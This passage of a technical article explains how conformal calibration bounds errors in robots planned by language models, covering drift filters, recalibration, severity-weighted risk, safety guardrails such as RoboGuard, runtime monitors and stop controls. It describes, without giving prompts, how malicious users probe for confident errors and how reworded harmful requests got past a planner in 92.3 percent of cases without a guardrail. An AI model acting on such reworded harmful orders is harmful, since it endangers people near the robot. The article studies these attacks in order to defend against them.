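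p = (1 + number of the m instructions at least as far away)/(m + 1),

and the filter withholds it if p is below a chosen level δ. The experiments used m = 50 and δ = 0.05, so the filter withheld an instruction only if at most one of the 50 was as far from the reference set.

By the rank argument, the filter withholds an ordinary instruction with probability at most δ, but there is no similar guarantee that it catches unusual ones.

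The test used GPT-5.2's translations into signal temporal logic. The researchers calibrated the system on formulas of one length, then tested it with the same acceptance threshold on formulas of each length. The limit on joint risk was again 10 percent.

| Propositions in calibration formulas | Propositions in test formulas | Joint risk, no filter | Joint risk, with filter | Withheld by the filter |
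|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Up to 2 (no shift) | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| Up to 2 | 3 | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Up to 2 | 4 or more | 8.3% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| 3 | Up to 2 | 10.9% | 2.6% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 3 (no shift) | 12.5% | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 4 or more | 12.3% | 7.6% | 25.3% |
| 4 or more | Up to 2 | 10.9% | 2.6% | 32.1% |
| 4 or more | 3 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 2.6% |
| 4 or more | 4 or more (no shift) | 13.7% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

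Without the filter, joint risk exceeded the limit in four of the six shifts. The filter lowered it in five of the six and left only one above 10 percent. Joint risk fell from 12.3 to 7.6 percent for a system calibrated on three propositions and tested on four or more. It stayed at 15.1 percent for a system calibrated on four or more and tested on three, because the acceptance threshold would have withheld every instruction that the filter caught.

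The result depends on the direction of the shift because the filter measures how unusual an instruction looks. Instructions with three propositions resemble both shorter and longer ones, so they stand out less from a set of long instructions than long instructions do from a set of short ones.

Joint risk also exceeded the limit in two of the three cases without a shift, at 12.5 and 13.7 percent before filtering. In the paper's main test, which averages over many calibration sets, it was 9.7 and 9.4 percent for the same two groups. The drift test's figures may be higher because its fixed thresholds came from unlucky calibration sets. Since the limit was exceeded even without a shift, not all of the excess in the shifted cases is due to the shift. When the test formulas had four or more propositions, joint risk was lower with calibration on shorter formulas than with calibration on formulas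 of the same length.

The filter also withholds useful translations. It rejected 39.5 percent of the shortest instructions when the system had been calibrated on three propositions. In the four shifts where it made the most difference, it removed 5.2 to 15.6 percent of instructions that the acceptance threshold would have let through. Of those removed, 39 to 72 percent had wrong translations and the rest had correct ones.

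If a person is nearby, the filter could make the robot ask a question instead of refusing, regardless of the language model's confidence. Instructions about relaying messages would probably look unusual next to a set of delivery instructions, so a filter might have caught many of the confident errors in ConformalNL2LTL's test, though nobody appears to have tried it there. It would not help when a new user gives familiar instructions but means something different by them, because it checks only the words.

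### Recalibrating after a change

Engineers can restore the guarantee by recalibrating if they know what has changed and can collect representative scenarios. A small set from a customer's home may be practical, since 29 scenarios can support even the stricter guarantee when the robot is allowed to fail up to 15 percent of the time. With so few scenarios, however, the robot will ask many questions. The customer should provide the labels.

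A new language model is easier to handle than a new home, because the engineers can reuse the old scenarios. If the robot chooses from a fixed list of actions, the labels remain valid and the engineers need only compute new scores. But KnowNo's planner writes its own options, so somebody has to label the new ones. If an outside company hosts the model and may update it without notice, the engineers can regularly rerun a fixed set of scenarios and recalibrate when the scores change.

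Users who adapt to the robot are harder to handle because their orders depend partly on how it behaves. If recalibration lowers the threshold and the robot starts asking more questions, people may give clearer orders or do difficult jobs themselves. The new calibration set then describes how they behaved before the change, and engineers may need to keep recalibrating until the orders stabilize.

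## Why a set that contains the correct plan does not make the robot safe

Recalibration can restore the coverage guarantee after a change, but even a perfectly calibrated robot can start a fire. The guarantee limits how often, on average over all orders, the prediction set misses the action the person intended. Safety also depends on how often the robot is wrong when it moves without asking and how much damage its mistakes do.

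### Mistakes among the actions nobody checked

A robot acts wrongly without asking only when its set is a wrong singleton, which happens in at most a share α of all orders. If the robot acts alone in a share s of orders, then

P(wrong | acts alone) ≤ α/s.

In the kitchen test of Ren and colleagues, α was 0.15, which set a target success rate of 85 percent. The robot asked for help with 67 percent of orders and acted alone on the other 33 percent. It could be wrong on up to 0.15/0.33, or 45 percent, of the orders it handled alone. Calibration therefore guarantees only that the robot is right at least 55 percent of the time when it acts without asking, even though the overall target is 85 percent.

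| α | Help rate 20% | Help rate 67% | Help rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 19% | 45% | no limit |
| 0.05 | 6% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 10% |

*Highest possible error rate among actions the robot takes alone.*

Lowering the allowed error rate α does not always lower the bound, because it also makes the robot ask for help more often. If lowering α from 0.15 to 0.05 raised the help rate from 67 to 90 percent, the bound would rise from 45 to 50 percent.

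The error rate among the robot's unassisted actions can be far below the bound, because in some failures the robot asks for help and the person halts it. In the kitchen test, 13 of every 100 plans were wrong. If the robot acted alone in all 13, 39 percent of its unassisted actions were wrong. If it asked for help in 8 of the 13 and the person halted it, the figure is 15 percent.

Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo with GPT-4 in a similar kitchen, with the same 85 percent target. Of the decisions it made without asking for help, 35.3 percent were wrong.

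Asking for help less often at the same α lowers the upper bound on the error rate among missions the robot finishes without asking. At a 95 percent target, *CoFineLLM*'s conformal training term let the robot finish more missions without asking, which lowers this bound from 12 to 10 percent.

Engineers can also calibrate on wrong actions instead of missed options. For each calibration scenario, the loss is 1 if the planner's top option is wrong and fewer than two options reach the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold can only add options, so the loss never rises as the robot becomes more cautious, as conformal risk control requires. The error rate the user allows then covers only unassisted mistakes, and the robot does not have to ask extra questions to avoid harmless halts. This limit still applies to all orders, like a translator's joint risk, so the error rate among unassisted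 actions can be higher than the limit.

### A misplaced cup and a fire

The failure allowance gives every failure the same weight. KnowNo's kitchen test used seven equally common types of instruction, one of which involved a potential hazard, such as putting the metal bowl in the microwave. A robot that got every instruction of that type wrong and all the others right would complete 86 percent of its instructions, which meets an 85 percent target.

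Conformal risk control can also weight failures by severity. Engineers could assign a cost of 1 to a fire and 0.001 to a misplaced cup, and then choose the threshold so that the average cost per order stays below a limit β. With n calibration scenarios, the rule is

n/(n+1) × (average cost) + 1/(n+1) ≤ β.

The second term is what the next order would add if it caused a fire. Even if the robot does no harm in any calibration scenario, the rule requires n ≥ 1/β − 1. A limit equivalent to one fire per 1,000 orders therefore needs at least 999 scenarios, and one per 100,000 needs at least 99,999. At the speed Ren and colleagues labelled single-step scenarios, 999 would take about four hours and 99,999 about 375 hours. The work would take longer than that, because somebody has to judge how much harm each wrong option would do as well as which option is right.

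Limiting only the average loss also allows trade-offs that few users would accept. A limit of β = 0.001 permits either a misplaced cup on every order or a fire on one order in 1,000. Engineers can avoid this by setting a separate limit for fires, calibrating once for each limit, and using the lower of the two thresholds.

Collecting hazardous scenarios on purpose reduces the amount of data needed. If at most 2 percent of orders involve a hazard and the robot fails on no more than 5 percent of those, hazardous failures occur on at most one order in 1,000. Calibrating for that 5 percent limit takes only 19 scenarios, provided that they are representative of the hazards in deployment. The robot must then either recognise hazardous orders and apply the stricter threshold to them, or apply that threshold to every order and ask more questions.

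### When the intended action is dangerous

In KnowNo's proof, the correct option is the one the person wants. If she asks the robot to put a metal bowl in the microwave and the labellers mark that action as correct, better calibration makes the robot more likely to do it.

Liang and colleagues label refusal as the correct answer when an instruction is unsafe, such as an order to dry a shirt or an iPad in the microwave. The coverage guarantee then applies to refusals, which the planner is prompted to express by choosing "an option not listed here". But the guarantee depends on the labellers' judgement of what is safe. In one worked example from their prompts, both a plastic and a ceramic plate are acceptable for the microwave, although some plastics soften in the heat.

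Introspective Planning is a method that has the planner reason about safety before it scores the options. Beforehand, a language model receives 400 tasks and the options people marked as valid, and explains why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, software finds the three stored tasks with the most similar instructions and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then lists options for the new scene and writes its own explanation.

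In the direct prediction version, the model names the options it considers valid. In the conformal version, the explanation goes into the multiple-choice prompt, and calibration turns the letter probabilities into a prediction set. Engineers must keep the calibration tasks separate from the stored ones, because a calibration task that retrieved its own explanation would get an unusually good score, and the threshold would be too high for new orders.

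The safety test adds trays, pans, plates, clothes and electronics to KnowNo's kitchen, along with an oven, a deep fryer, a grill and a freezer. In one scene, a person asks the robot to bake cookies, and the counter holds a metal, a glass and a plastic tray. The robot should offer the metal and glass trays, which are both safe, and leave out the plastic one. Liang and colleagues measure how often a prediction set contains an unsafe option and how often the robot is certain of an unsafe action.

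| | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set contains the intended option | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asks although the task is clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong when certain | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Set contains an unsafe option | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Certain of an unsafe action | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

*GPT-4 on 200 test scenarios, with an 85 percent target for the two conformal methods.*

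Calibrated introspection more than halved the share of sets with an unsafe option and removed most of the needless questions. It did not reduce how often the robot was certain of an unsafe action, though the difference from KnowNo was a single scenario. With GPT-3.5, calibrated introspection produced no unsafe options or actions, while KnowNo had unsafe options in 12 percent of its sets.

Most of these scenarios carry little danger. On a separate set of safety-critical scenarios, KnowNo's sets contained the intended option 83 percent of the time, close to the target, but 64 percent of the sets also contained an unsafe option. If the person picked the unsafe option from one in 50 of those sets, the robot would do something dangerous on about 1.3 percent of orders. Introspective Planning reduced the share of sets with an unsafe option to 6 percent, but it did so using direct prediction, which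 has no conformal guarantee.

Direct prediction also beat the conformal version on nearly every measure in the main test. It succeeded in 193 of 200 scenarios. If nobody chose the method for its results on those scenarios, we can be 99 percent confident that its long-run success rate is at least 92 percent. A test on fresh scenarios therefore provides a guarantee too, under much the same assumptions as conformal prediction, although Liang and colleagues present the results as a trade-off between performance and a guarantee of success. The advantage of conformal prediction is that the user can set the success rate in advance, which matters most when the uncalibrated method falls short of that rate.

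Software could also delete unsafe options before the person sees them. This would reduce a set with a metal and a plastic bowl to one option, so the robot would not need to ask. But the software may delete the option the person wanted. If engineers also run the deletion step during calibration and give a wrongly deleted option a confidence of zero, the coverage guarantee accounts for these errors.

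### Scene descriptions and arms that fail

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the text given to the planner describes the scene correctly and that the arm can carry out the chosen action. The kitchen robot's arm succeeded on only about 87 percent of correct plans. If the arm is equally likely to fail on any plan, completing 85 percent of tasks requires 97 percent of plans to be correct. No value of α can raise the completion rate above 87 percent.

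An error in the scene description can be more dangerous than a failed grasp. If the vision software labels a metal bowl as plastic, the planner may confidently put it in the microwave, and a safety rule about metal bowls will not apply. Ren and colleagues hope to include uncertainty from perception and the arm in the calibration.

One way to do this for perception is to calibrate with the robot's own camera. Engineers would run each calibration scene through the vision software and label the correct action by looking at the real objects. Scenes that the software describes wrongly would then tend to produce high nonconformity scores and so lower the threshold. The robot would ask for help more often, and the person could look at the bowls herself.

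*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calibrates perception and planning separately for a model that plans driving manoeuvres from camera images. If the calibrated score for the objects in an image is below 0.7, the robot looks again by turning the camera, switching to another one or waiting briefly. This makes more sense than asking the user, who may not see the road any better. For the plan, the model outputs its confidence that the plan obeys ten rules, such as □(pedestrian → wait). The researchers calibrated this confidence on 400 images, using true answers from software that checks plans against temporal-logic formulas.

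In a test on 50 driving scenes, four plans broke a rule, and all four scored below the cut-off of 0.7. Withholding plans below the cut-off therefore reduced violations from 8 percent to zero, though with 50 scenes the true rate could be as high as 6 percent. The paper also treats the calibrated perception score as a lower bound on the probability that a particular object's label is right, but conformal prediction does not provide such a bound. The conformal guarantee also requires an allowance fixed in advance, but this method derives it from the confidences for each image.

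A robot can also plan for the worst label that perception has not ruled out. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a wheeled robot that builds a map as it drives. Each square of the map gets a prediction set of labels. The robot has to stay 4 metres away from people but only half a metre from trees, so if a square's set contains both labels, the robot stays 4 metres from that square. If this leaves no path to the goal, the robot explores to narrow down the labels.

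The calibration score for each environment is the worst error over all the squares the robot observes on ten sample paths, so the guarantee covers the whole map. In simulation with a 90 percent target, the robot completed 96.7 percent of missions, compared with 65.6 percent when it relied on the most likely label, but its paths were almost 50 percent longer. Most failures with the most likely label happened because something, such as trees in front of a person, blocked part of the view. When the researchers changed the lighting and rearranged the trees, the share of maps with every label covered fell from 90 to 80 percent, while mission success fell only to 93.4 percent. The system does not use a language model, and its guarantee excludes objects that the sensor fails to detect.

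### Vague orders and missing skills

Yuan and colleagues relax KnowNo's assumption that the arm can carry out any plan. Their robot's motor policy, trained on human demonstrations, first proposes ten possible movements. A learned simulator predicts the outcome of each movement, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. These descriptions become the multiple-choice options, along with "none of the above". The calibrated prediction set then determines what happens next:

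- If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant.
- If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls and corrects the movement, and the robot learns from the correction.

A policy can lack the required movement and hide the ambiguity of an order at the same time. Suppose someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of her dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model asked to choose among the options tends to favour that hole and overlook the possibility that she is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues have the model list the possible intentions first, and then average over them:

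P(option) = Σ P(intention) × P(option | intention).

In an invented example, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the user being right-handed and 0.4 to her being left-handed. It assigns the right-hand hole 0.95 if she is right-handed and 0.05 if she is left-handed, and the remainder in each case goes to "none of the above". Overall, the right-hand hole gets 0.59 and "none of the above" gets 0.41. Both exceed the threshold of 0.3, so the robot asks which hole she meant. If she answers "left", only "none of the above" should remain, and the robot asks for a demonstration.

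The researchers tested the system on a real arm that put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. Each task had 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions, and the target was 85 percent. In the cup task, calibrated questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points compared with the uncalibrated system, and learning from corrections added another 15. Each gain amounts to only three of the 20 trials. The final success rate over both kinds of instruction was 85 percent.

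The system also required less human effort. In the cup task, people intervened for 6 percent of the robot's steps, compared with 10 percent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 percent when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. Each spoken question counted as one step. In the block task, the success rate fell slightly short of the target, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of simulating precise contact. The guarantee assumes that the simulated outcomes and their descriptions are correct, so the arm's execution errors, which KnowNo does not account for, can still cause failures if the simulator mispredicts them.

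### Instructions written to mislead the robot

Calibration averages over orders from ordinary users. Someone who wants the robot to do harm can study how it responds, look for the rare orders on which the planner is confident and wrong, and repeat them. Those orders are not draws from the calibration distribution, so a failure rate of 1 percent over ordinary orders does not limit how often the robot fails on them.

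Coverage may even help a malicious user. The guarantee defines the correct option as the one the user intends, so a robot that reliably does what its user intends will also do so when the intent is harmful. If the robot asks for clarification, the user will only confirm the harmful order. A filter for unusual instructions catches some misleading orders, but a malicious user can phrase his in ordinary words.

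### Safety rules kept apart from the user's order

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, separate the safety rules from the order. Their system, RoboGuard, starts with rules that the robot's designer writes in English, such as not to harm anyone. A language model that never sees the user's instruction reads these rules and the robot's current map, and then writes a temporal-logic formula for each rule as it applies to that place. The conjunction of these formulas is the safety specification:

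φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.

Another language model plans the task. Software converts its plan into logic and checks it against the safety specification φ_safe. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. If it fails, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies the specification. The check repeats because the map can change during a mission. In one trial, someone told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot search, but once a person appeared on the map, it added a rule against approaching them.

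In simulation, the planner by itself refused almost all plainly worded harmful requests. But when an attack program reworded the requests, the robot carried out 92.3 percent of them without RoboGuard and 2.3 percent with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2 percent when the attack program had access to the system's internal state. RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks.

Every plan that RoboGuard lets through satisfies φ_safe, but the formula may not capture what the designer meant. The remaining failures came from missing or inadequate formulas. Some scenes, for example, required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the model could not reason step by step, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. Writing safety formulas is a translation problem, so engineers could also use a calibrated translator for it, though the guarantee would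 cover only scenes like those in the calibration set.

Keeping the safety formula separate also protects against honest mistakes. Most users would not think to include "never put metal in the microwave" in an order, and if one did, the translator might drop it. With a separate rule, a translation error can still send the robot on the wrong mission, but the robot must obey the rule during that mission too.

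### Monitors and a stop control

A plan can pass every check and still become dangerous while the robot carries it out. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a monitor that keeps a short record of the robot's recent actions and checks the record against rules about time, such as rules to prevent overheating. If a rule requires an action that the robot has not taken, the monitor inserts that action into the plan, and the robot resumes its task.

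Simpler filters can act just before each movement. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes them as less general than checks in formal logic but efficient at protecting against immediate hazards such as collisions. A filter that uses a distance sensor does not depend on how the language model interprets the order.

The person also needs a way to stop the robot at any time. KnowNo's user can halt it when it asks a question, but the dangerous mistakes are the ones it makes without asking. The stop control should bypass the language model, which might misread a spoken "stop" or treat it as a new order. The control helps only if someone is close enough to notice the problem in time. Engineers also have to decide what the robot does when stopped, since freezing in place would be dangerous if it were holding a hot pan over a child.

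| What goes wrong | Calibrated question | Separate safety rule | Person with a stop control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plastic bowls, and the planner is unsure which one the user means | resolves it | no help, since both are safe | can stop a wrong choice |
| The planner is certain of the metal bowl | robot does not ask | blocks it | can stop it if she notices |
| The user insists on the metal bowl | confirms the order | blocks it | unlikely to stop it |
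| The camera reports the metal bowl as plastic | robot may not ask | does not apply | can stop it if she notices |

### One layer among several

Ren and colleagues guarantee task completion and do not claim their method makes a robot safe. Defenders of calibrated asking can also point out that safety rules cannot replace it. A rule can forbid the metal bowl but cannot determine which of two plastic bowls the user wants. Only the user knows that, and calibration gives the robot a measurable way to decide when to ask.

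On this view, a high allowed failure rate, α, is reasonable when other safety layers handle the hazards. Few people would accept a 15 percent failure rate if a failure could cause a fire, but many would if a separate rule prevented fires and the remaining failures were misplaced cups. The user could then choose α by weighing wasted time against interruptions, while engineers set much stricter limits for the hazards.

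The argument depends on the layers failing in different situations. Suppose the planner chooses a dangerous action on 5 percent of orders and the safety check misses 4 percent of dangerous actions. If the check misses them equally often in every kind of scene, dangerous actions get through on 0.2 percent of orders. But if the planner's dangerous choices all come from scenes where the camera has misread an object, and the check relies on the same camera, it may miss nearly all of them. Engineers therefore have to test the layers together, and at least one layer should use a source of information that the planner does not, such as a heat sensor in the microwave or a person watching the robot.
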